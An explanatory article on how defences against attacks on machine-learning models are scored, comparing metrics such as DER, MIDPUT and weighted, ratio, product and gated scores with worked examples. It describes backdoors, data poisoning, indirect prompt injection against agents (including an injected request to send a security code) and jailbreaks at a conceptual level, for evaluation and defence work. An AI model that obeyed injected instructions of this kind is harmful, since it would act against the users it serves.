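# Combined scores for machine-learning defences: weighing mitigation, accuracy damage and cost, and when the rankings mislead

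## What is measured when a machine-learning defence is scored?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. People who can tamper with those examples, or with the inputs the model later receives, can make it misbehave. A defence is a change to the data, the training, the model or the surrounding system that is meant to make such attacks fail. Defences have side effects. For example, a filter that blocks malicious inputs also blocks some innocent ones, and a second model that checks the first one's work needs additional computing power. Researchers may therefore measure how well a defence stops attacks, how much it harms ordinary use, and how much it costs to run. Many then combine these measurements into a single number, called a composite score, and rank defences by it.

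### The attacks, and a defence against each

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes and by the attacker's goal. Six kinds of attack are enough for what follows.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at prediction time, often so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data.

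Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model performs badly, either overall or on chosen targets. Spammers once sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter. Data sanitisation removes suspect examples before training begins. One early method removed any example that lowered the model's accuracy when added.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor may classify ordinary photographs correctly but assign every photograph with a certain small patch to the class the attacker picked. Defenders try to remove the behaviour by pruning the neurons responsible or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on clean data.

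Some attackers want information and don't try to change the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether the training data included a particular person's record. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, that alone is a breach of privacy. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee built into the training procedure, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. In model extraction, the attacker queries somebody else's model and uses the answers to build a working copy. The owner can make this harder by limiting the number of queries.

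The last kind concerns agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email client or a banking service. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent might read. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of it. In one of its settings, a user may ask how many appointments are in today's calendar, while the attacker injects an instruction to send them a security code. One defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the user's request.

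### Mitigation

The basic measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

For evasion attacks, researchers often report the matching figure for the defender, accuracy under attack (also called robust accuracy). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the number of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly, divided by the number of inputs in the test.

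The attack success rate (ASR) and the accuracy under attack need not add up to 100%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, counts a triggered image towards the ASR when the model assigns it to the attacker's class, and towards accuracy when the model assigns it to its true class. An image assigned to any other class counts towards neither. Suppose that after a defence, the model assigns 5 of 100 triggered images to the attacker's class, 80 to their true classes and 15 to other classes. The ASR is 5% and the accuracy under attack is 80%. For the remaining 15 images, the defence has prevented the attacker's chosen result but has not restored the correct one.

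An attack success rate (ASR) is specific to the attack used. A stock attack runs as published, whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack is tailored to the defence by someone who knows about it. A defence that works against a stock attack may therefore fail against an adaptive one. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, apply this distinction to attackers who cannot see inside the model.

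Nor does a low ASR by itself show that a defence has done anything. For that one needs the undefended baseline, the same model facing the same attack with no defence in place:

mitigation = ASR without the defence − ASR with the defence

Where researchers use accuracy under attack, mitigation is the rise in that accuracy. The baseline can greatly affect how a result should be interpreted. In an experiment in *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter named PIGuard lowered the ASR of a stock attack on the language model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no filter, so the mitigation was under ten percentage points. For backdoors, the baseline is the model with its backdoor still in place, since the defender starts with that model.

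### Collateral damage and deployment cost

Collateral damage is what a defence takes away from legitimate use. For a classifier, the usual yardstick is clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with:

collateral damage = clean accuracy without the defence − clean accuracy with the defence

For an agent, the share of benign tasks it completes replaces clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues call this share benign utility and measure it with no attack present. They distinguish it from utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent still does the user's task properly despite an injection meant to divert it.

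PIGuard did large collateral damage in the *AutoDojo* experiment, cutting benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Filters of this sort commonly do such damage through false alarms. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. A defence can also do no damage but give no protection. In *PIArena* (2026), another test of prompt injection, PromptArmor left benign utility at 74% and the ASR of a simple direct attack at 56%, both the same as without a defence.

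Deployment cost is the extra compute, time, memory, tokens, data or labour that the defence needs:

deployment cost = resources used with the defence − resources used without it

Researchers often give a defence's overhead as a ratio. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) call a defence efficient if it adds only a constant overhead in running time and memory over the unprotected classifier. They also consider ease of installation, which they describe as important in practice but hard to define mathematically.

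Defences can require different resources at different times. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation before the model is deployed, because the trainer has to keep generating new attacks. Several of the backdoor defences in BackdoorBench need clean data, which in its tests amounted to 5% of the training set. Other defences add computation with every use. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the defended runs made about fifteen times as many calls to the language model. Defences can also reduce resource use. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of defences in combination, describes a pair that used 0.60 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) as the baseline. One of the pair restricts which tools the agent can use.

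### An example from raw counts

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, gives counts small enough to work through by hand. It tested an agent based on a small language model on AgentDojo cases, once alone and once with a guard that uses the model's fast classification mode.

| | Without the guard | With the guard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16 of 64 (25.0%) | 4 of 64 (6.25%) | mitigation: 18.75 points |
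| Benign tasks completed | 23 of 32 (71.9%) | 13 of 32 (40.6%) | collateral damage: 31.25 points |

The differences are in percentage points, one percentage subtracted from another. In relative terms, the guard removed 75% of the successful attacks and about 43% of the completed tasks. A "75% reduction" and a fall of "18.75 points" both describe the same drop of twelve successful attacks, so it helps to check which figure a paper reports.

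Measuring deployment cost requires two more counts, the tokens used with and without the guard. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the 96 cases used 2.0 million tokens without the guard and 2.5 million with it. The guard would then add 0.5 million tokens, an increase of 25%.

### Why people want one number

Three separate measurements make it hard to choose between defences. A company that wants to protect its customer-service agent will probably buy one product, so it has to rank the candidates. A table in which one product leads on security, another on benign utility and a third on price does not rank them.

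Leaderboards have the same difficulty on a larger scale. A typical BackdoorBench setting tests 16 defences against 12 attacks, or 192 pairs. Across all datasets, models and amounts of poisoned data, the benchmark contains 11,492 pairs. Each has a clean accuracy, an ASR and an accuracy under attack, which gives tens of thousands of figures, too many to rank defences by reading them all. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy, and show it in a coloured grid where strong and weak pairs stand out.

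A single score is also useful for tuning a defence. One of the defences that Potdevin and colleagues tested adds random noise to an image before the classifier sees it, which is meant to mask the attacker's alteration. One setting controls the amount of noise, and it has to be high enough to mask the alteration but low enough that the classifier can still recognise the image. An engineer can try fifty values and let a program keep the best, but must first tell the program what "best" means. The simplest way is to give it one quantity to maximise.

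### When one defence is plainly better

Defences can sometimes be ranked without combining their measurements. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) contains an example, from a set of newly generated prompt-injection cases. PromptArmor and a detector named DeBERTa both reduced the ASR from 17.5% to 7.5%, but the agent's utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with DeBERTa. PromptArmor therefore dominates on these two measurements, and no sensible combined score could rank DeBERTa higher.

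Whether one defence dominates another depends on which measurements are compared. If PromptArmor turned out to cost more to run than DeBERTa, neither would dominate the other once cost was included.

The same experiment included CaMeL, a design that limits what untrusted text can make an agent do. CaMeL had the lowest ASR, 2.5%, and a utility of 27.5%. It is more secure than PromptArmor but less useful, so neither dominates. Vassilev and colleagues make the general point using a graph of accuracy against robustness. If a new method is better on one axis and worse on the other, the graph alone is not enough to call it an improvement. Likewise, the guard in Mayoral-Vilches's test does not dominate having no guard, because the unguarded agent completed ten more tasks.

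Even when one option looks clearly better, the choice can't be made from the measurements alone. In *DefenseComposer*, a stack of four defences reached an ASR of 0.0% but completed just 2 of 40 benign tasks (5%). The pair of defences that saved tokens had an ASR of 0.4% and completed 77.5% of the tasks. Nearly everyone would choose the pair, and rightly. But the stack is 0.4 percentage points better on security, so choosing the pair requires a judgement about how much that difference matters.

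The view is easier to dispute for CaMeL and PromptArmor. CaMeL's attack success rate is 5 points lower than PromptArmor's, but its utility is also 62.5 points lower. Anyone who trades the two at a fixed rate and ranks CaMeL first is treating one point of attack success rate as worth more than 12.5 points of utility. That may be reasonable for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it is hard to justify for one that books meeting rooms.

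## How are the measurements combined into one score?

Most composite scores trade attack success against lost utility at a fixed rate, as the comparison of CaMeL with PromptArmor required. To build one, someone has to choose the quantities, orient them so that higher is always better (or always worse), put them on a common scale, give each a weight and combine the results. Any of these five steps can change which defence ranks first.

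### The steps on an invented example

Suppose an image classifier faces one attack, and three defences are on offer. All the figures are invented.

| | ASR | Clean accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 95% | 1× |
| X | 40% | 87% | 8× |
| Y | 20% | 93% | 1.2× |
| Z | 55% | 94.5% | 1.1× |

Y dominates X, so any sensible score will rank Y above X. Z is harder to place because it stops the fewest attacks but does almost no damage to accuracy and has almost no cost.

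Choosing which quantities to combine is easy here because there are only three. Real tests measure more, and some of the measurements overlap. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for a team of seven language-model agents that handles financial requests such as transfers. It recorded attack success, the harm done by the compromised agents, the harm across the whole team and the impact of each run, among other things. A successful attack tends to raise several of these at once, so a score that includes them all partly counts the same failure more than once.

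An improvement in any of the quantities must then raise the score. A high ASR is bad, so adding it to accuracy would reward a defence for letting attacks through. The example avoids this by using changes from the undefended baseline, counting the fall in ASR in a defence's favour and the accuracy loss and extra compute against it. This step is easy to get wrong. The results tables in *HARP* mark "stealth" with an upward arrow, meaning that higher is better, but stealth is the share of manipulations that the final answer conceals, and the text treats a high value as a weakness of the defence.

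Normalisation comes next, because points of ASR, points of accuracy and multiples of compute have different units. Dividing each by a reference amount removes the units:

M = fall in ASR ÷ 90 points

D = accuracy loss ÷ 10 points

C = extra compute ÷ 10×

M equals 1 for a defence that stops every attack, D equals 1 for a defence that costs ten points of accuracy, and C equals 1 for a defence that adds ten times the baseline's compute. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is

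Score = 0.6M − 0.3D − 0.1C

For X this gives 0.333 − 0.240 − 0.070 = 0.023.

| | M | D | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.778 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.405 |
| Z | 0.389 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.217 |
| X | 0.556 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.023 |

The relative importance of mitigation and accuracy in the score depends on both the weights and the reference amounts. Each one-point reduction in ASR adds 0.6 ÷ 90, or about 0.0067, and each point of accuracy lost subtracts 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.03. Losing one point of accuracy therefore cancels out a 4.5-point reduction in ASR, even though mitigation has twice the weight.

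Changing a reference amount can change the ranking. Suppose we divide the accuracy loss by the full baseline accuracy of 95 points instead of by 10 points. With the weights still at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, X now scores 0.238 and Z scores 0.231, so X overtakes Z.

The same thing happens with real measurements. With equal weights, the guard that Mayoral-Vilches tested scores worse than no guard in percentage points (a gain of 18.75 against a loss of 31.25) but better in relative changes (a gain of 75% against a loss of about 43%).

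### DER, and what a score of 0.5 means

The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Wu and colleagues report in BackdoorBench, first appeared in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023). With the ASR and the accuracy written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is

DER = ½ [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1]

DER subtracts the fall in accuracy from the fall in ASR, then adds 1 and halves the result to move it from a scale of −1 to 1 onto a scale of 0 to 1. The "max" terms replace negative values with zero, so any rise in accuracy or ASR counts as no change. A defence scores a perfect 1 if it takes the ASR from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. DER has no term for deployment cost.

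Doing nothing gets a DER of 0.5, because ASR and accuracy both fall by zero, leaving half of the added 1. A defence that removes 90 points of ASR and 90 points of accuracy also scores ½ (0.9 − 0.9 + 1) = 0.5. If the classifier started at 95% accuracy, it now gets only 5% of images right. DER therefore ranks a model that works well but has no protection equal to one that is safe only because it no longer works.

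In *TARE*, a study of how backdoor benchmarks count lost accuracy, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) computed average DERs from BackdoorBench's public results. The averages below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the training images poisoned. Each average covers the same four attacks and is on a scale of 0 to 100, where doing nothing scores 50. The last column undoes the adding and halving to give the average fall in ASR minus the average fall in accuracy, in points, with any rise still counted as zero.

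| Defence | Average DER | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 94.69 | 89.4 |
| ABL | 90.26 | 80.5 |
| I-BAU | 88.62 | 77.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.25 | 48.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72.20 | 44.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.89 | 43.8 |
| NAD | 71.85 | 43.7 |
| CLP | 53.44 | 6.9 |
| Spectral | 50.70 | 1.4 |
| D-BR | 50.28 | 0.6 |
| DBD | 49.50 | −1.0 |
| AC | 49.45 | −1.1 |

Leaving the backdoor alone scores 50. AC, which looks for poisoned images by grouping the model's internal responses to them, scores slightly less than that, even though its score is a bit more than half that of ANP, which switches off suspicious neurons. CLP scores 53.44 and ANP scores 94.69, so CLP's gain over doing nothing is about one thirteenth of ANP's. Four of the twelve defences score within a point of 50.

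A defence can average near 50 because it changed very little, because it removed the backdoor but ruined the classifier, or because it did one on some attacks and the other on the rest. Only the separate figures for ASR and accuracy can show which happened. Scores well below 50 are easier to interpret. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, five of thirteen defences scored below 50 at the same level of poisoning. The lowest was D-BR at 42.13, which means that on average it reduced accuracy by nearly 16 points more than it reduced ASR.

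For the invented defences, the DER scores are 0.84 for Y, 0.71 for X and 0.67 for Z. Y still leads, but X and Z have swapped places compared with the three-term score. They swap because the two scores weigh accuracy differently. X removes 15 more points of ASR than Z but loses 7.5 more points of accuracy. DER weighs a point of each equally, which favours X, while the three-term score counts a point of accuracy as much as 4.5 points of ASR, which favours Z. X also needs eight times the baseline's compute, which DER leaves out, but this doesn't explain the swap. Without the compute term, the three-term score would rise only to 0.093 for X and 0.218 for Z, so Z would stay ahead of X.

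### The same subtraction elsewhere

Researchers in other areas have arrived at much the same formula. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, proposed a score called MIDPUT for defences against membership inference:

MIDPUT = (sum of the falls in ASR over six attacks) ÷ 6 − fall in accuracy

MIDPUT also has a per-attack version, which is the fall in that attack's ASR minus the fall in accuracy. Unless one of DER's "max" terms comes into play, this equals twice the DER minus 1, so the two scores rank defences identically. Doing nothing scores 0 in MIDPUT, so the sign shows whether a defence scores better or worse than no defence. MIDPUT has no "max" terms, so a defence that makes an attack more successful gets a lower score for it.

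Because MIDPUT averages over six attacks, good results against some can offset a failure against another, which cannot happen with DER for a single attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defence lowers the ASR of five attacks by 12 points each, does nothing against the sixth and lowers accuracy by 2 points. The average fall in ASR is 10 points, so MIDPUT is 0.08. Against the sixth attack alone, the score is −0.02. If that attack is LiRA, the defence has a positive average score despite failing against an attack that Forough and Haddadi describe as one of the strongest known. They warn that the average is not a worst-case guarantee and that conclusions about security should come mainly from the results for each attack.

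MIDPUT nominally ranges from −1 to 1, but the highest score a defence can achieve in practice is also limited by how well the attack worked beforehand. The ASR of a membership inference attack is the share of records that the attacker classifies correctly as in or out of the training data. If half the records are in, guessing is right 50% of the time. A MIDPUT of 0.10 is therefore excellent against an attack with an ASR of 60% but poor against one with an ASR of 90%, because the defence can lower the first by only 10 percentage points before the attacker does no better than guessing, and the second by 40.

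MIDPUT does not include computational overhead, although the same paper compares defences on it. The paper lists MemGuard, which perturbs the model's outputs, as having a high overhead at prediction time, and SELENA trains 25 sub-models in the paper's configuration, but neither fact affects their MIDPUT scores.

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, use the subtraction for jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. Their defence, also called AlcaTRAz, inserts punctuation at chosen places in the prompt to disrupt the attack. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 10. On malicious prompts, 10 means full compliance with the request, and on benign prompts it means a full and direct answer. The score is

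S = (malicious grade without the defence − malicious grade with it) + (benign grade with the defence − benign grade without it)

Both bracketed terms are positive when the defence helps, and both use the same grading scale. The paper adds them with equal weights, which it calls a reporting convention. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's overall averages.

| | Malicious grade | Benign grade | S |
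|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.65 | 8.62 | 0 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 | 1.90 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 8.28 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 | −2.17 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 5.70 | −2.25 |

Llama Guard, a filter that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, has by far the lowest malicious grade. But it also left nearly all benign questions unanswered in this test, and its loss of 7.52 on the benign grade outweighs its gain of 5.35 on the malicious grade. AlcaTRAz dominates RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization on the two grades, so it ranks above them without a combined score. The formula is needed only for the comparison with Llama Guard, where the choice of equal weights affects the ranking.

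The paper's headline figure instead counts how often each of the four defences has the highest S across all pairings of a model with an attack. AlcaTRAz wins 73.4% of the pairings, RA-LLM 23.5%, Goal Prioritization 3.0% and Llama Guard about 0.1%. Goal Prioritization wins more pairings than Llama Guard despite a slightly lower average S, because the count doesn't reflect the size of each win or defeat. The four shares add up to 100%, so the comparison excludes the undefended model, and "best" means only the best of the four defences.

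S has no cost term either, but the objective that the program used to design AlcaTRAz does. The program searched for punctuation rules that lowered the malicious grade, with a small penalty for making prompts longer and no term for benign answers. It therefore optimised the defence for mitigation and cost, whereas S measures mitigation and collateral damage.

### A score for detectors

Some defences work by detection, and their scores often use the detector's error rates. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model together without handing over their data, and a malicious device can send a harmful update. A defence may examine the updates and discard suspicious ones. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, rate such defences with

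Composite score = 100 × [0.6 × recall + 0.4 × (1 − false positive rate)]

Recall is the share of malicious participants the defence catches, and the false positive rate is the share of honest ones it flags. Recall gets the larger weight because, according to the paper, missing an attack usually does more harm than temporarily excluding an honest participant.

A defence that flags nobody has a recall of 0 and a false positive rate of 0, so it scores 40. A defence that flags everybody has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so it scores 60. Flagging participants at random with any fixed probability gives a score between 40 and 60. A defender could throw away every update, preventing any training, and still beat a score of 55, which might look modestly competent.

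The formula leaves out the accuracy of the shared model and the resources needed to check the updates. It uses false positives as a proxy for collateral damage. The proxy is imperfect because discarding an honest update may hardly matter if many similar ones remain, or it may remove the only examples of some class.

### Adding deployment cost

Published scores that carry all three terms appear to be few. Rahman and colleagues give one, as an objective for choosing a defence. Lower values are better:

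J = λ₁ × ASR/100 + λ₂ × local harm + λ₃ × impact + λ₄ × (1 − utility) + λ₅ × latency + λ₆ × tokens

The λs are weights, none of them negative, which the paper leaves to whoever deploys the system. Local harm is how far the compromised agents' work departs from what they produce without the attack. Impact is a grade for how badly the run went. Latency and tokens are first normalised by the min-max method. For latency this means

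normalised latency = (latency − lowest latency) ÷ (highest latency − lowest latency)

where the lowest and highest values come from the defences under comparison. The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The fastest defence gets 0 and the slowest gets 1, and tokens work the same way.

Even this objective omits the harm across the whole team. It includes the harm done by the compromised agents, but the paper's main argument is that harm spreads from those agents to the rest of the team. The omission affects the score of IntegrityGuard, the paper's own defence, which checks each agent's finished work against the evidence that agent used. In tests with a single compromised agent, IntegrityGuard raised the harm done by that agent from 0.22 to 0.30 but lowered the harm across the team from 0.87 to 0.82. The objective includes only the increase. It also omits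 labour and memory.

Including both latency and token use is easier to justify. In the same tests, IntegrityGuard had the highest token use of the five settings but the lowest latency, slightly lower than with no defence. A score that included only latency would have made it look efficient.

| Score | Mitigation | Collateral damage | Deployment cost | Doing nothing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | fall in ASR | fall in accuracy | none | 0.5 |
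| MIDPUT | average fall in ASR over six attacks | fall in accuracy | none | 0 |
| S, from Reš and colleagues | fall in malicious grade | fall in benign grade | none | 0 |
| Composite score, from Sun and colleagues | recall | false positives only | none | 40 |
| J, from Rahman and colleagues | ASR, local harm, impact | lost utility | latency, tokens | depends on the other entries |

Reviewers sometimes rate defences by judgement instead. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri do this in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of defences for self-driving cars, robots and similar machines. They use their framework, AS-ADS, to rate 30 defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource efficiency.

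Two of those four headings concern cost, which gets less attention in most calculated scores. Neither measured attack success nor clean accuracy has its own heading. Ratings like these can cover qualities that nobody has measured on a common test, and they let a reviewer compare papers that used different datasets. But two reviewers may rate the same defence differently, and readers have no calculation to check.

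### Sums, ratios, products and gates

DER, MIDPUT, S, J and the composite score for detectors are all weighted sums, so a defence can make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere. This is reasonable over a modest range, since most people would accept losing another half a point of accuracy to gain another twenty points of mitigation. It stops being reasonable at the extremes, as with the wrecked classifier that gets the same DER as an undefended one.

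A ratio divides benefit by harm or cost. *MTD-Playground* (2026), a network-security paper, evaluates defences that keep changing a network's configuration to confuse intruders. Its effectiveness ratio divides an index of disruption to the attacker by an index of operational overhead. A machine-learning version might divide the fall in ASR by the loss of accuracy. This gives the invented defences X, Y and Z scores of 6.25, 35 and 70, so Z ranks first although it still lets 55% of attacks through.

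Ratios favour small interventions. A defence that lowered ASR by one point and accuracy by a hundredth of a point would score 100 and rank above all three. A ratio also becomes infinite when only its denominator is zero, and it is undefined for doing nothing, where both numbers are zero. "Mitigation per unit of cost" is useful when a defender can buy more of the same defence until the budget runs out, as with hours of manual review, but much less useful for choosing one defence to install.

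A product score multiplies shares, such as the share of attacks removed and the share of accuracy kept. If either share is close to zero, so is the score, however high the other is. The defence that removed 90 points from both attack success and accuracy would keep 5/95 of the accuracy and score about 0.05, while doing nothing scores 0. For agents, the score could multiply the share of attacks that fail by the share of benign tasks completed. The four-defence stack in *DefenseComposer* would then score 0.05, and the pair that saved tokens would score 0.77. Another pair in the same study, with an ASR of 0.0% and half the tasks completed, would score 0.50. That score leaves out the pair's latency of 934.7 seconds, as a sum of the same two terms would.

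The last method is a gate, a minimum that a defence must meet to count at all. *COHORT* (2026), which tests ways of hardening computer networks, counts a change as successful only if it disrupts a replayed attack and leaves legitimate connections working. A change that breaks those connections fails, however much it disrupts the attack. An evaluator can use a gate to rule out the useless extremes and then rank the remaining defences on another measure.

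A gate has to cover every way a defence can fail. Xu and colleagues point out that a limit on the remaining ASR is easy to meet by destroying the model, so it needs a minimum level of utility beside it. A gate can also let a tiny difference in accuracy change which defence wins. If the invented classifier must keep at least 92% accuracy, X fails and Y, at 93%, comes first on mitigation. Had Y's accuracy been 91.9%, Y would have failed too, and the much weaker Z would have won.

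| Method | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three terms | 0.023 | 0.405 | 0.217 | Y, Z, X |
| DER | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.67 | Y, X, Z |
| Ratio: fall in ASR ÷ accuracy loss | 6.25 | 35 | 70 | Z, Y, X |
| Product: share of attacks removed × share of accuracy kept | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.39 | Y, X, Z |
| Gate: accuracy of at least 92%, then fall in ASR | fails | 70 | 35 | Y, Z |

Y comes out above X every time, as it must, because Y dominates X. The position of Z depends entirely on the method.

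### How a third defence can reverse two others

A weakness of min-max normalisation is that its scale depends on the best and worst entries, so adding or removing one defence can change the scores of the others.

Suppose we compare only X and Z, with the same weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. X has the larger fall in ASR, the larger accuracy loss and the higher compute cost, so its normalised value is 1 on all three measurements and Z's is 0. X scores 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and Z scores 0, so X ranks higher.

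Adding Y raises the maximum fall in ASR to 70 points, so X's score for its 50-point fall drops from 1 to (50 − 35) ÷ (70 − 35), or about 0.43. X's accuracy and compute penalties don't change, because X is still the worst on both.

| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with two defences | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Score with three defences | −0.14 | 0 | 0.54 |

Z now ranks above X, although nobody has changed or retested either of them. Including the undefended baseline in the comparison instead of Y also puts Z ahead, with 0.40 to X's 0.20.

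The measurements in *HARP* show the same effect. The calculation below uses its averages for a single compromised agent, takes the impact on attacked runs as the impact term, and sets all six weights to 1 purely for illustration. A lower score is better.

| | J with all five settings | J without ToolSafe |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| React-sandwich | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| LlamaFirewall | 1.88 | 2.31 |
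| IntegrityGuard | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| ToolSafe | 2.04 | – |

LlamaFirewall ranks above IntegrityGuard when ToolSafe is in the comparison, but removing ToolSafe reverses their order. ToolSafe is the slowest of the five defences. Without it, LlamaFirewall is the slowest, so its normalised latency rises from 0.57 to 1. Someone could therefore improve LlamaFirewall's score by adding a slower defence to the comparison.

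Another odd result in the table is that the setting with no defence gets the best score. This is partly because the objective scales attack success and latency differently. It divides the ASR by 100, so the gap between the best and worst settings, 25.33% and 58.00%, becomes only 0.33. Latency is min-max normalised, so the gap between the fastest and slowest settings is always 1, even if the slowest takes only 1% longer. Although the weights are supposedly equal, latency therefore has about three times the range of attack success across these five settings.

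A count of wins also depends on which defences are compared. Reš and colleagues left out a defence that makes random character edits because it would have been a near-variant of AlcaTRAz. If they had included it, the two might have split many of the wins, and AlcaTRAz's score of 73.4% could have fallen sharply even though AlcaTRAz worked just as well.

Fixed reference amounts avoid the problem. In the original three-term score, M, D and C depend only on a defence's own measurements, the baseline and the three reference amounts, so adding a defence can't change another's score. DER, MIDPUT and S have the same advantage. The evaluator has to choose the reference amounts, ideally before seeing the results. For instance, if an operator could tolerate losing at most ten points of accuracy, 10 is a sensible divisor regardless of which other defences are compared.

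## How should the weights be chosen, and how much do they matter?

Once the reference amounts are fixed, the order of the defences depends on the weights. Together, the weights and reference amounts set how much of one quantity makes up for a loss of another, as the three-term score showed. If we divide the accuracy loss by 20 points instead of 10 and double its weight from 0.3 to 0.6, every score stays the same. We therefore can't interpret "security counts twice as much as accuracy" without knowing what the evaluator divided each quantity by.

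The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries, likewise objects that people usually choose weights to express importance, although the weights in a weighted sum act as trade-offs. The handbook also shows how easily a change of units can affect the scores. It scores two imaginary countries on temperature and humidity, dividing each figure by the leading country's and weighting the two measures equally. One country's score rises slightly from 2003 to 2004 when temperature is measured in Celsius, but falls when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit.

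Accuracy and error rate measure the same thing on different scales, but switching between them can reverse a ranking even when the measurements and weights stay the same. Suppose we score the invented defences X and Z by the relative fall in ASR minus the relative worsening of the classifier, with equal weights. X lowers accuracy by 8.4% in relative terms, so if we use accuracy, X scores 0.47 and beats Z, which scores 0.38. The same damage raises X's error rate from 5% to 13%, an increase of 160%, so if we use error rate, X scores −1.04 and loses to Z, which scores 0.29.

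### Equal weights

Most country indices use equal weights, as do DER, MIDPUT and S. The main advantage of equal weights is that they are hard to rig. Authors who propose a score often propose a defence in the same paper, and equal weights leave them less room to favour it. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012), which compared weighting schemes for an index of economic well-being, reached a similar conclusion. The index's original weights did best among the explicit weights tested, but they were controversial, and equal weights remained "least objectionable".

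That is a reason to expect fewer arguments, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking is right. The OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights, and that using them can hide the lack of any basis for the choice.

Equal weights can also favour whichever goal has the most terms. The objective that Rahman and colleagues proposed has three terms for the attack, one for lost utility and two for running costs. If all six weights are equal, the attack gets half of the total and utility gets a sixth. Anyone who added a fourth measure of attack damage would reduce utility's share to a seventh, probably without meaning to.

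### Asking experts

The simplest way to get weights from experts is to ask each of them to divide 100 points among the quantities, then average the answers. This is quick and easy to explain, but the OECD handbook warns that people become inconsistent when they have to weigh more than about ten quantities.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from an expert's comparisons of two quantities at a time. For each pair, the expert says which matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. For example, an expert might say that mitigation matters twice as much as collateral damage, damage three times as much as cost, and mitigation six times as much as cost.

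| | Mitigation | Damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Damage | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights come from the principal eigenvector of this table. With three quantities, they can be found more simply by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and scaling the three results to add up to 1. This gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights in the three-term score.

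These answers agree perfectly, since 2 × 3 = 6. Real answers often don't, and AHP measures the disagreement with a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfect agreement and, by the usual rule of thumb, acceptable below 0.1. If the expert had changed just one answer, saying that mitigation matters only three times as much as cost, the ratio would be about 0.05, so the consistency check would not flag a problem. But the weights would become 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, and X's score would drop from 0.023 to −0.07, taking X from slightly better than no defence to worse.

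In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) used AHP to score the severity of attacks on machine-learning systems. They arranged the features of an attack in a hierarchy, with the attacker's access and knowledge, the impact, the complexity and the success rate at the top. Experts compared only features on the same level, which kept the number of questions down. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to access substitute training data or sensor data.

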